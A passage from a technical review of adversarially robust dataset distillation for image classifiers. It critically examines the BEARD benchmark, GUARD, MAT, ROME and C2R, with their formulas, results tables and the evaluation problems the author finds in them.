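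A few of the accuracies at 8/255 are higher, and they show why testing with one attack isn't enough. SRe2L data with 50 images per class gave 9.89% under Jitter but 0.01% under PGD, so Jitter was the weaker attack. On IDM data with 50 images per class, PGD was the weak attack. It left 2.53% accuracy, compared with 0.66% for the one-step attack and 0.04% for CW. A one-step attack beating an iterative one is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues listed. The cause may be a mild form of the saturation seen with adv-KIP, since CW compares raw class scores and did better than PGD.

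On ImageNet-1K, even a perturbation of 2/255 reduces accuracy to almost zero. A model trained on the SRe2L set with 50 images per class had 46.13% clean accuracy and 0.01% under AutoAttack, while one trained on the original images had 69.76% and 0.00%.

### Networks, augmentation and resolution

The robustness a distilled set gives also depends on the network trained on it. Most results in the table come from the same small network used to distill the data. Wu, Du and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 sets distilled with the small network. With 50 MTT images per class, its accuracy under PGD at 2/255 was 7.08%, compared with 19.19% for the original architecture. That is close to the 6.28% that a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary photographs kept under AutoAttack in the three-level experiments. With DC data, the ResNet-18 had no robust accuracy at any of the three sizes they tried.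 They attribute this to overfitting, since DC uses no augmentation and such a small dataset is too easy for a network of that size.

So the advantage over the original images may be partly due to the small network. A fair test would compare distilled and original data on each architecture.

The paper also varied one component at a time, always on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class. Without augmentation, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 was 16.00%. Random flips alone raised it to 21.76%, crops alone to 16.73%, and DSA's full set of augmentations to 19.11%. Clean accuracy was highest with the full set. On the robust features dataset, however, Li and colleagues found that crops helped more than flips. Neither result is therefore a general rule, though both show that augmentation matters.

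Resolution had a larger effect. A method called IDC fits several shrunken pictures into the space of one synthetic image. Shrinking by a factor of two raised clean accuracy from 51.81% to 62.06% and lowered robust accuracy by less than a point. At a factor of four, robust accuracy fell from 21.27% to 8.91%, though clean accuracy was still nine points higher than without shrinking. Wu, Du and colleagues suspect that the small pictures lose important information. Changing the number of clusters that DREAM uses had little effect on robust accuracy, which stayed between 20.56% and 21.88%.

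### Frequencies and mixed batches

The first version of the benchmark paper looked for an explanation in the images' frequencies. Low frequencies carry overall shapes and smooth areas, and high frequencies carry fine detail, which a convolutional network can use even where a person can't interpret it. The team measured how the energy of distilled images divides between the two. Because the original dataset has many more images than the distilled one, they compared the two datasets by extracting the principal components of each, pairing those that correlate best, and measuring how similar each pair is at low and high frequencies.

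The idea is that images with more high-frequency content might teach a network more fragile patterns. But the paper also links high frequencies with robust features and low frequencies with non-robust ones, which suggests the opposite. Both measurements can show only a correlation. To test whether high frequencies matter, one would have to filter them out of a distilled set, train a network on what remains and repeat the attack.

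The same version also includes an experiment that used distilled images to supplement real ones. One group of networks trained on the original photographs with augmentation, while another also received some distilled images in every batch, with all other settings equal. The paper reports that mixing in a certain proportion of distilled images improved robustness, and presents this as a way to gain some robustness without repeatedly generating adversarial examples. This would take little extra compute for anyone who already has a distilled set. But using a small set in every batch repeats its images many times, so a better control would repeat an equal number of real photographs. The latest version of the paper leaves out both the frequency analysis and the mixing experiment.

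### BEARD and its summary scores

*BEARD* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a second benchmark, with a public leaderboard. It covers DC, DSA, DM, MTT, IDM and a Bayesian method called BACON, on the same three small datasets, with 1, 10 and 50 images per class. The attacks are FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The benchmark includes targeted and untargeted attacks, and its datasets and trained networks are public so others can add to them.

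Zhou and colleagues object that DD-RobustBench scores each dataset size separately and ignores how long an attack takes. They want one score per method that covers all sizes and attacks, and they build it from two quantities. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The attack success time (AST) is the average time needed to produce an adversarial example that works. The scores are

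$$\mathrm{RR}=100\left(1-\frac{\text{mean ASR}}{\text{max ASR}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{AE}=100\cdot\frac{\text{mean AST}}{\text{max AST}},$$

$$\mathrm{CREI}=\alpha\,\mathrm{RR}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AE}.$$

RR is the robustness ratio, AE is the attack efficiency ratio, and CREI is the comprehensive robustness-efficiency index. The means and maxima run over models and attacks, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. Despite the name, a high AE means that attacks are slow, which is good for the defender.

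The robustness ratio (RR) can give strange results because, as written, it takes the mean and the maximum over the same models and attacks. If attacks on one method succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time for its three dataset sizes, the mean is 40% and RR is 33. If attacks on another method succeed 10% of the time for each size, RR is 0 because the mean equals the maximum, even though these attacks succeed much less often.

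Using one maximum for the whole leaderboard would fix that, but it would favor weak classifiers even more than the drop rate does. A model with 20% clean accuracy can't have a success rate above 20%, because an attack counts as a success only on images the model had classified correctly. If the shared maximum is 60%, a model that falls from 20% to zero gets an RR of 67, and one that falls from 80% to 30% gets 17.

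Attack time is also a doubtful measure of robustness. Ten steps of PGD take about as long on a robust network as on a non-robust one of the same architecture, and masked gradients can make the search for adversarial examples slow even when they are plentiful. Reporting clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at several perturbation budgets, separately for each dataset size, takes more space than a single index but avoids these problems.

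## GUARD and MAT: smoother loss and adversarially trained trajectories

Most distillation methods use a network trained on the real photographs to guide the creation of synthetic ones. Two methods published in 2025 aim to make the synthetic data more robust by using a more robust guide. GUARD gives the guide a smoother loss, which takes less computation than adversarial training. MAT trains its guides adversarially and fits the synthetic images to the path the guides' weights take during training.

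Xue, Li and colleagues proposed GUARD in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization* (2024; presented at AAAI 2025). They first tried the direct approach of using an adversarially trained network as the guide in SRe2L. On ImageNette with ten images per class, this lowered clean accuracy from 42.42% to 12.81%, although the adversarial training used a budget of only 1/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 9.96%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

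Xue and colleagues suspect that adversarial training changes the meaning of images and that distillation magnifies the harm. This is doubtful, because a change of 1/255 barely alters a picture. Ordinary training on the robust features dataset, which also came from an adversarially trained network, gave 85% clean accuracy. A problem with the settings seems at least as likely, so the experiment is weak evidence against using adversarially trained guides.

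### Why low curvature limits an attacker

Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss on image $x$ and $v$ for the attacker's change. Near $x$, the loss is approximately

$$\tilde\ell(x+v)=\ell(x)+\nabla\ell(x)^{\top}v+\tfrac12\,v^{\top}Hv .$$

The second term is the slope of the loss. The third is its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, and $H$ (the Hessian) is the table of second derivatives. If the Euclidean length of the change is at most $\rho$, then

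$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\tilde\ell(x+v)\;\le\;\ell(x)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|+\tfrac12\,\rho^2\lambda_1(x),$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1, its gradient has length 0.2 and the attacker's budget is 0.5. With a curvature of 4, the bound is $0.1+0.1+0.5=0.7$. With a curvature of 0.4, it is only 0.25. If the cross-entropy loss is below about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the model still predicts it. The attack must therefore fail at the lower curvature, as long as the quadratic approximation is accurate, but might succeed at the higher one.

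Xue and colleagues drop the gradient term from the bound, arguing that gradients are small near the optimum of a convex loss, and concentrate on curvature. Computing $\lambda_1$ exactly for every image would take too much time, so they measure how far the gradient changes over a short step. Earlier work had found that the loss gradient tends to point in nearly the same direction as the sharpest curvature. They therefore step along $z=\nabla\ell(x)/\|\nabla\ell(x)\|$ and train the guide with

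$$\ell_R(x)=\ell(x)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $h$ is the length of the step and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If the curvature along $z$ is 4, a step of 0.5 changes the gradient by 2 and the penalty is $4\lambda$. If the curvature is 0.4, the same step gives a penalty of $0.04\lambda$. CURE, a 2019 defence, had already reduced curvature while training a classifier directly.

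GUARD borrows an idea from adversarial training by using $x+hz$, the image that a one-step gradient attack would produce. Its penalty uses that image only to measure the change in the gradient, whereas adversarial training would lower the loss on it.

The penalty is also zero when the loss is saturated, meaning the network is so confident that the gradient is zero at both $x$ and $x+hz$, even if adversarial examples lie nearby. A low penalty therefore doesn't prove robustness, and GUARD needs to be tested with an attack that doesn't use the gradient of the loss.

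### From the guide to the user's network

In SRe2L, the penalty applies only to the first stage, when the guide learns from the original photographs. Xue and colleagues train this guide, a ResNet-18, for 50 epochs with $h=3$ and $\lambda=100$. They then use it to synthesise the images in 2,000 steps and to generate soft labels. The user trains a new ResNet-18 on these images and labels for 300 epochs.

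The method needs the new network to inherit the guide's smoothness. Xue and colleagues support it with a proposition about a distilled image $x'$ of class $c$:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\tilde\ell(x'+v)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{x\sim D_c}\Big[\ell(x)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|+\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_1(x)\Big]+L\sigma ,$$

where $D_c$ is the distribution of real images in the class. A feature extractor places $x'$ within a distance $\sigma$ of the average features of those images, and $L$ limits how fast the attacked loss can change as the features change. Xue and colleagues assume that $\sigma$ is small for well-distilled data. They conclude that later methods can concentrate on robustness for the distilled images "without worrying" about transfer to real ones.

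The proposition doesn't justify that conclusion. Both sides of the inequality concern the same network, so it can't show that a second network will be smooth. It also shows only that if the loss is low and smooth on the real images, the attacked loss on the distilled image is low. A user needs the reverse, because the new network learns from the distilled images and has to withstand attacks on real ones.

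The proof also assumes that the loss is convex in the pixels and that the feature extractor is linear and invertible. Convexity implies that the loss on the grey blur produced by averaging many truck photographs is no higher than the average loss on the photographs themselves. The loss is convex for a linear classifier with cross-entropy, but not in general for a deep network. Xue and colleagues concede that these assumptions are fairly strong.

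So only experiments can support the assumption that a network inherits smoothness from the distilled data. The best direct evidence is that Hessian eigenvalues at real images were closer to zero for a network trained on GUARD data than for one trained on ordinary distilled data, so some smoothness did carry over.

It could have carried over through the images or through the labels. A smooth guide's probabilities change slowly from one image to the next, so a network that learns to reproduce them may become smooth from the labels alone. Training one network on GUARD images with an ordinary network's labels, and another on ordinary images with the GUARD network's labels, would separate the two effects.

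### GUARD under attack

Xue and colleagues tested GUARD on ImageNette, TinyImageNet and the full ImageNet-1K, with up to 100 images per class. The attacks included PGD with 100 steps, Square and AutoAttack, all with a budget of 1/255. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy for plain SRe2L, followed by that for SRe2L with GUARD.

| Dataset, images per class | Clean | PGD-100 | Square | AutoAttack |
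|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 10 | 42.42 / 57.93 | 4.76 / 23.87 | 22.77 / 44.07 | 4.99 / 19.69 |
| ImageNette, 50 | 80.15 / 80.86 | 12.30 / 41.42 | 61.50 / 72.81 | 12.91 / 42.47 |
| ImageNette, 100 | 85.83 / 83.39 | 31.65 / 57.50 | 19.18 / 77.68 | 17.93 / 64.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 10 | 33.18 / 37.00 | 1.08 / 6.39 | 15.85 / 19.53 | 0.79 / 4.91 |
| TinyImageNet, 50 | 56.42 / 55.61 | 0.27 / 15.63 | 15.50 / 36.93 | 0.16 / 13.84 |
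| TinyImageNet, 100 | 59.30 / 60.13 | 0.25 / 13.79 | 17.74 / 37.06 | 0.19 / 12.76 |
| ImageNet-1K, 10 | 21.30 / 27.25 | 0.55 / 5.25 | 18.02 / 17.88 | 0.34 / 3.33 |
| ImageNet-1K, 50 | 46.80 / 39.89 | 0.59 / 9.77 | 32.40 / 28.39 | 0.47 / 7.03 |

GUARD raised accuracy under AutoAttack in every row, by 3 to 47 points. Clean accuracy mostly rose or changed little, but it fell by seven points in the last row.

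On GUARD networks, Square is much weaker than PGD. With 50 images per class on ImageNette, for example, accuracy is 72.81% under Square and 41.42% under PGD. The networks evidently have gradients that attacks can use, so the gain doesn't look like the false robustness of adv-KIP, where Square reduced accuracy to almost zero on networks that PGD barely affected.

Some of the figures are odd. On ImageNette with 100 images per class, the GUARD network is seven points more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. AutoAttack includes a 100-step PGD attack, so it should rarely do so much worse, and the lower PGD figure of 57.50% is the one to use. For plain SRe2L, accuracy under Square falls from 61.50% to 19.18% when the dataset doubles, while clean accuracy rises, so the 47-point gain in the same row is hard to trust.

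Xue and colleagues' results contradict their further claim that GUARD consistently beats MTT. With ten images per class on ImageNette, networks trained on MTT data reached 58.43% clean accuracy and 33.72% under AutoAttack, compared with 57.93% and 19.69% for GUARD. GUARD led at 50 and 100 images per class. All these comparisons are rough because the MTT networks had a different architecture.

The GUARD paper's abstract states that the method outperforms standard adversarial training in both accuracy and robustness, but the experiments don't support this claim. The only adversarially trained competitor they include is the version of SRe2L that performed no better than guessing. They don't include a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on the original photographs and attacked at 1/255.

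Standard training on the original photographs is also missing, though it can do fairly well at such a small perturbation budget. In the benchmark by Wu, Du and colleagues, a small convolutional network trained on all of ImageNette kept 53.4% accuracy at 1/255. GUARD data reached that level only with 100 images per class. The networks and image sizes may differ, but a user would need to know whether distilling with GUARD gives more robustness than training on the original photographs.

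### Other hosts for the same penalty

Xue and colleagues tested GUARD outside SRe2L by adding its penalty to two other methods on CIFAR-10, including CDA, a newer method for very large datasets. With 50 images per class, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.46% to 31.96% with CDA and from 24.45% to 32.24% with SRe2L.

The other was DC, which matches gradients and has no separate stage for training a guide, so the penalty is applied at every step. DC computes the gradient of the penalised loss on real images with respect to the weights, then changes the synthetic images until the gradient of the ordinary loss on them matches it. As in Wu and colleagues' three-level method, the aim is to make a standard training step on the synthetic images imitate a step that makes the network more robust.

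With ten images per class, GUARD raised accuracy under AutoAttack only slightly, from 31.05% to 31.84%. With one image per class, accuracy fell from 24.33% to 14.99%, although the paper says that GUARD improved robustness consistently. The same column gives 46.88% under PGD for a network with 30.95% clean accuracy. An attack can't raise accuracy if it leaves misclassified images alone, so that figure must be an error.

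The SRe2L baseline on CIFAR-10 was also weak. Wu, Du and colleagues measured 63.28% clean accuracy and 35.34% under AutoAttack at 1/255 for plain SRe2L with 50 images per class. Xue and colleagues measured only 44.05% and 32.24% for SRe2L with GUARD. Assuming Xue and colleagues used the same budget here as elsewhere, a better-trained plain version beat the version with GUARD on both measures. Part of GUARD's advantage might disappear with a stronger baseline.

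Xue and colleagues also tested the decision to drop the gradient term by penalising the size of the gradient instead of its change, using several penalty weights. On ImageNette with 50 images per class, the best of these versions kept 35.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.47% for GUARD and 12.91% for plain SRe2L. Penalising curvature worked better, but penalising the gradient alone gave about three quarters of GUARD's improvement over SRe2L, so the term that the theory treats as negligible evidently matters in practice.

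### What GUARD saves

Xue and colleagues report that an update takes 0.007 seconds with GUARD and 2.198 seconds with adversarial training inside distillation, a ratio of about 300. The gap is smaller in their appendix, where GUARD slows an update by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 and adversarial training by a factor of 35 to 53 across three image sizes and two graphics cards. By these figures GUARD is 11 to 16 times faster, and the paper doesn't explain why the two measurements differ.

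The adversarial version also looks unusually slow. The factor of 50 probably means around 50 attack steps per batch. With ten steps, the factor would be about 11, and GUARD would be two to five times faster. GUARD saves this time only once, while training the guide, because the user trains without attacks either way.

### Following adversarially trained weights

Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, use full adversarial training at the synthesis stage, despite the computation it requires. Their method, MAT, builds on the trajectory matching used in MTT. MTT starts a student network from one of a teacher's saved checkpoints and optimizes the synthetic images so that training on them brings the student close to a later checkpoint.

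In MAT, the teacher trains on PGD examples with a budget of 4/255. The student takes ordinary gradient steps on unattacked synthetic images, which are meant to move its weights to where adversarial training took the teacher's. If this worked perfectly, the user would get an adversarially trained network without running an attack. MAT is the most direct attempt so far to make a dataset reproduce a whole run of adversarial training.

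The number of student steps, $N$, is flexible. MAT takes a rule from ATT, a later version of MTT, which lets the student train and picks the step at which its weights are closest to the target:

$$N=\arg\min_N\big\|\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\big\|^2 .$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the student's weights, which start at the teacher's checkpoint $\theta^*_t$, and $\theta^*_{t+M}$ is the later checkpoint.

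Simply replacing the standard teacher with an adversarially trained one made the data worse. On CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, clean accuracy fell from 55.28% to 50.62%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255 fell from 5.55% to 4.80%. Lai and colleagues attribute both drops to how fast weights change in adversarial training. They plotted the weights' variation during training and found that it was greater with adversarial training than with standard training.

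Large changes in the teacher's weights are hard for a student to copy. Suppose the student's steps on the synthetic images can move its weights by at most 10 units. If two of the teacher's checkpoints are 10 units apart, the student may be able to get from the first to the second. If they are 20 apart, it ends at least 10 units short, and the matching loss can't fall below $(10/20)^2=0.25$. The teacher also trains on new adversarial examples at every update, while the student trains on the same few images throughout.

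MAT therefore smooths the teacher's path with an exponential moving average:

$$\theta_t^{\mathrm{EMA}}=\alpha\,\theta_{t-1}^{\mathrm{EMA}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t .$$

The teacher trains as before, but MAT saves the averaged weights as checkpoints. If a weight alternated between 0.9 and 1.1, its average with $\alpha=0.99$ would stay within about 0.0005 of 1. The average still follows steady movement in one direction, with a delay.

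The next table shows what each change contributed, again on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class. Accuracies are in percent.

| Teacher's training | Smoothed path | Clean | PGD-10, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 55.28 | 5.55 |
| Adversarial | No | 50.62 | 4.80 |
| Standard | Yes | 51.65 | 7.03 |
| Adversarial | Yes | 53.03 | 11.85 |

Adversarial teachers helped only when MAT also smoothed their paths. The raw paths may be too erratic to match, but Lai and colleagues point out that averaging weights can also make the teacher itself more robust. The ablation doesn't separate these effects. Comparing the final matching loss for smoothed and unsmoothed paths would help, but the paper doesn't report those losses.

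Smoothing with $\alpha$ set to 0.99 or 0.999 gave similar results, but 0.9999 lowered both accuracies. At 0.9999, the average spans roughly 10,000 updates, so it lags well behind the teacher.

Even a good match on every segment may not be enough. During synthesis, the student always starts from one of the teacher's checkpoints. A user's network starts from random weights and has to follow the whole path, so small early errors may carry it away from the region where the images match the teacher. The matching loss also treats all weights alike, so two networks with similar weights can differ in robustness.

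### MAT under attack

Lai and colleagues tested MAT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They trained a convolutional network with three blocks, or four for TinyImageNet, from scratch for 500 epochs and averaged the results over five runs. The main attack was ten-step PGD, at 4/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 2/255 for TinyImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD, in percent.

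| Dataset, images per class | ATT | MAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 37.30 / 5.58 | 35.96 / 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 55.28 / 5.55 | 53.04 / 11.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 64.35 / 2.87 | 62.86 / 10.72 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 14.57 / 2.68 | 17.58 / 4.11 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 29.50 / 2.26 | 34.21 / 4.53 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 | 35.09 / 1.31 | 39.52 / 3.98 |
| TinyImageNet, 10 | 11.56 / 0.01 | 12.22 / 1.67 |
| TinyImageNet, 50 | 23.49 / 0.98 | 22.06 / 4.21 |

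MAT had the highest accuracy under PGD of the methods compared, and it lost little or no clean accuracy. The improvement is clearest with 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, where the next best method, DSA, had 4.27% accuracy under PGD. With one image per class, plain distribution matching reached 11.77%, not far below MAT.

The absolute level is low, though. MAT's best result on CIFAR-10, 14.33%, is not far above the 10% that always answering "cat" would get.

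Adversarial training does far better. Lai and colleagues compare MAT only with other distilled datasets, but Tsilivis and colleagues adversarially trained a similarly small, simple CNN that kept 26.18% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, twice the budget used for MAT. Its clean accuracy of 58.07% lies between those of the two larger MAT sets. Most of the teacher's robustness therefore probably doesn't transfer to the student.

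Lai and colleagues report one AutoAttack test, on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. MAT's accuracy was 12.21%, about two points lower than under PGD, so masked gradients are probably not a large problem. The caption gives ten images per class and the text gives one, but the other numbers match the results for one. The baseline row is labeled ATT but contains MTT's numbers. Its accuracy is also higher under AutoAttack (8.21%) than under PGD (6.48%), which is suspicious because AutoAttack is the stronger attack. The paper has no AutoAttack results for the larger sets, where MAT's advantage under PGD is greatest.

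With one image per class, that advantage may be negligible under AutoAttack. Wu, Du and colleagues measured 11.17% at 4/255 for plain distribution matching with a similar network, only a percentage point below MAT.

Robustness transferred only partly to other architectures. Lai and colleagues used their small network to make CIFAR-10 data with one image per class, then trained three other networks on it. Accuracy under PGD was 11.75% for AlexNet, 7.06% for ResNet-18 and 5.16% for VGG11, compared with 14.33% for the original architecture. All three did better than with MTT data, but ResNet-18 and VGG11 fell below the 10% that a model would get by always answering "cat".

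The choice of adversarial training method also mattered. On CIFAR-10 with one image per class, teachers trained with TRADES gave 7.27% accuracy under PGD, and teachers trained with MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images, gave 9.99%. Ordinary PGD training was clearly better, at 14.33%. How well a teacher's training trajectory suits matching may be as important as how robust the teacher becomes.

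Lai and colleagues also trained teachers against stronger attacks, with budgets of 6/255 and 8/255, and tested the resulting data at 4/255. Both clean and robust accuracy were lower than with teachers trained at 4/255. They suggest that strong attacks damage the trajectories that guide distillation. If so, MAT can't easily provide robustness at the standard budget of 8/255.

Lai and colleagues also examined the images with a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. It separated the classes in MTT data but not in MAT data, which they take as a sign that the MAT images resemble adversarial examples. The network might equally have failed because the images are unlike any photographs it had seen. Attacking ordinary photographs and comparing the features would be a better test.

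The paper gives no running times. Synthesising the data requires adversarially training the teachers and then matching their trajectories, which takes more computation than training one robust network of the same size. Training on the finished data takes little computation. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, 500 epochs over the 500 images are equivalent to about five passes over the original training set.

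### Comparing the two

Lai and colleagues criticise Xue and colleagues for testing GUARD only under relatively weak attacks. The criticism is fair about the perturbation budget, since 1/255 is a quarter of the budget used to test MAT on CIFAR-10. But GUARD was tested with a better choice of attacks, with AutoAttack and Square used on every dataset and size. Neither team adapted an attack to its method, for instance by transferring adversarial examples from the guide network.

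We can't tell from the published results whether GUARD or MAT is better, because the two teams used different networks and budgets and neither tested the other's data. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD but leaves both methods out of its main comparison. A fair test would train the same network separately on GUARD and MAT datasets of equal size and run AutoAttack at several budgets, with standard and adversarial training on the original photographs as controls.

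## ROME and C2R: matching the features of clean and attacked images

Plain distribution matching fits the average features of synthetic images to those of real photographs. In *ROME is Forged in Adversity*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead matched the synthetic images to attacked photographs. A year later, Li and colleagues (a different group from the Li and colleagues who retested the robust features dataset) built on ROME in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* with a method called C2R (Contrastive Curriculum for Robust Dataset Distillation). Both methods run attacks while making the data, whereas GUARD, by Xue and colleagues, smooths the loss of a guide network.

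### The information bottleneck behind ROME

ROME starts from the information bottleneck, a principle for choosing a representation $Z$ of an input $X$ with label $Y$. In ROME, $Z$ stands for a network's internal features. The principle uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. If the features determine the label among ten equally likely classes, $I(Y;Z)$ is about 3.3 bits. If they are unrelated to the label, it is zero. The bottleneck maximises

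$$I(Y;Z)-\beta\,I(X;Z),$$

which rewards features for predicting the label and charges them, at a price $\beta$, for whatever else they retain about the input.

This alone would not produce robustness, because fragile patterns predict the label well on clean images. Zhou and colleagues therefore change the second term to $I(X;Z\mid\hat X)$, where $X$ is now a synthetic image and $\hat X$ an attacked photograph of the same class. This term is the information that the features contain about the synthetic image beyond what the attacked photograph provides. A pattern that the attack removes is part of this extra information, so the objective penalises it.

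Neither quantity is easy to compute for a deep network, so ROME works with a lower bound,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\log q(y\mid z)-\beta\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid\hat x)}\Big],$$

and then replaces each half with something simpler. The first half becomes the accuracy term, the average cross-entropy of the synthetic images in each class $c$:

$$L_{\text{acc}}=\sum_c\frac1{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}\mathrm{CE}\big(y_c,f(x)\big).$$

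Here $f$ is a pretrained network that already resists attacks. A synthetic truck has a low loss only if this network recognises it as a truck, presumably by its robust features. The second half becomes the distance between class averages,

$$L_{\text{rob}}=\sum_c\Big\|\frac1{|X_c|}\sum_{x\in X_c}e(x)-\frac1{|\hat X_c|}\sum_{\hat x\in\hat X_c}e(\hat x)\Big\|^2,$$

where $e$ gives the activations of an embedding layer. ROME minimises $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{acc}}+\alpha L_{\text{rob}}$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

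Suppose two features both average 1.0 over photographs of trucks, and an attack lowers the first to 0.9 and the second to −0.5. Ordinary distribution matching would produce synthetic trucks that average 1.0 on both features, and a network trained on them would learn to rely on both. ROME's targets are 0.9 and −0.5 instead. A network trained on those images can still use the first feature to recognise trucks, but nothing in the images links a high value of the second to trucks. The effect resembles that of storing adversarial examples with their correct labels, which gave a surprising amount of robustness in the three-level experiments. ROME, however, compresses them into a few images.

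Zhou and colleagues get from the second half of the bound to a squared distance through Pinsker's inequality, under which the squared total variation distance between two distributions is at most half their Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average of the log ratio above). A small divergence therefore guarantees a small distance, but ROME would need a small distance to guarantee a small divergence. If one distribution gives 1% probability to an outcome that the other rules out, the distance may be only 0.01 while the divergence is infinite. Matching averages is weaker still, since features of 0 and 2 have the same average as features of 1 and 1. Minimising the two terms therefore doesn't guarantee a large value of the original objective, and the bottleneck is best read as the motivation for ROME.

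ROME needs a robust pretrained network, which also limits how much computation the method can save. As with the robust features dataset and MAT, somebody has to do adversarial training first.

### What ROME's team reports

Zhou and colleagues tested ROME on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 1, 10 and 50 images per class, against targeted and untargeted white-box attacks as well as black-box attacks. They report maximum improvements of nearly 40% under white-box attacks and nearly 35% under black-box attacks.

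These percentages are gains in the Improved Robustness Ratio (I-RR), not in robust accuracy, and each is the largest gain found in any setting. I-RR refines a ratio that the same two lead authors had introduced in *BEARD*. A large gain in the original ratio can go with a small change in robust accuracy. Readers who want ROME's accuracies under AutoAttack have to turn to Li and colleagues, who compared ROME with their own method.

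Zhou and colleagues also argue against the alternative of distilling a dataset in the usual way and then training on it adversarially. They say that retraining takes too much computation and often lowers clean accuracy. The loss of accuracy is a fair objection, but the computation is a weak one when the dataset is this small. With 50 images per class, CIFAR-10 shrinks to 500 images, and a pass of ten-step adversarial training over them takes about as much computation as standard training on 5,500 images, a ninth of the original set. Adversarial training on distilled data would be a useful baseline for every method of this kind.

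### C2R and the smallest margins

Li and colleagues criticize ROME for treating all attacked images alike, although some are much closer to being misclassified than others, and for matching class averages without pushing different classes apart.

They describe ROME's matching term as requiring the average features of clean synthetic images to match those of attacked copies of the same images. Zhou and colleagues, who invented ROME, give a slightly different definition, in which the attacked images are original photographs. The two versions may behave differently, because the first only requires features to stay stable under attack and doesn't compare them with those of real pictures.

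C2R measures how close an image is to an error by its robust margin. If $f_k(x)$ is the network's raw score for class $k$, the ordinary margin is the lead of the correct class,

$$g(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}f_k(x),$$

and the robust margin $\underline m(x)$ is the smallest value that $g$ takes anywhere within the perturbation budget. The network withstands every permitted attack on an image exactly when $\underline m(x)>0$. To estimate this minimum, C2R runs an attack, records the margin $\hat m(x)$ that remains and gives the image the score

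$$s(x)=\max\{0,\;1-\hat m(x)\}.$$

It then sorts the images by this score and works through them in batches, highest first. This ordering, called the attack-aware curriculum, adds no term to the loss.

Robust accuracy is the share of images whose margin is above zero, so the size of the worst margin doesn't affect it. The argument for this order, that robust error depends on the smallest margins, is therefore not quite right. Suppose three images have robust margins of −5, −0.1 and 0.2, so that only the third is robust. C2R puts the first image at the front. If training then raises that image's margin from −5 to −3, robust accuracy is still one in three. Raising the second image's margin by only 0.2 would double it. The paper's abstract refers to margins near zero. Images with such margins do matter most, but the score ranks images with very negative margins above them.

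The paper's appendix presents the curriculum as equivalent to a loss that gives more weight to images with small margins. But sorting changes only when each image is used, so if every image still appears once per pass, they all have the same weight. The appendix also says that the focus on margins describes the optimisation, not measured margins, and leaves margin statistics to future work.

### Pulling attacked copies close and rivals apart

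C2R replaces ROME's matching of averages with a contrastive loss, which compares individual images. For each image $x_i$ in a batch of $M$, the positives $P(i)$ are its own attacked copy and all other images of its class, clean and attacked. The candidates $A(i)$ are these positives together with the images of all other classes. The loss is

$$L_{\text{con}}=-\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac1{|P(i)|}\sum_{a\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{g_{i,a}/\tau}}{\sum_{b\in A(i)}e^{g_{i,b}/\tau}},$$

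where $g_{i,a}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of $x_i$ and $a$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss concentrates on the most similar images.

To see this concentration in a small example, suppose $\tau=0.1$ and an image has one positive at similarity 0.9 and two images of other classes at 0.8 and 0.1. The loss is about 0.31. Lowering the 0.8 similarity to 0.5 cuts the loss to 0.02, while lowering the 0.1 similarity by the same amount barely changes it. The loss therefore mainly reduces similarity to the class that an attacker could reach most easily.

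Comparing every pair in a batch takes a lot of computation, so C2R keeps a queue of recent features for each class. It uses a random projection to a few dimensions to find the most similar entries from other classes, then computes the loss on their full features. The full objective is $(1-\eta)L_{\text{perf}}+\eta L_{\text{con}}$, where $L_{\text{perf}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on the synthetic images. Li and colleagues use $\eta=0.4$ for 1 and 10 images per class and 0.6 for 50, after comparing several values by average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

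Both the score and the contrastive loss need fresh attacks at every round. To save time, C2R uses a line-search version of PGD.

1. Start from the perturbation saved for this image in the previous round.
2. If the loss at that point has not fallen since then, reuse the perturbation unchanged.
3. Otherwise compute the gradient once and take its sign as the direction.
4. Try two or three step sizes in that direction, for example 0.5/255, 1/255 and 2/255, and keep the one that gives the highest loss.

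Trying a step size takes only a forward pass, which is less computation than computing another gradient. The standard step size is always among those tried, so the result is at least as strong as a single PGD step from the same starting point, though it may be weaker than ten steps.

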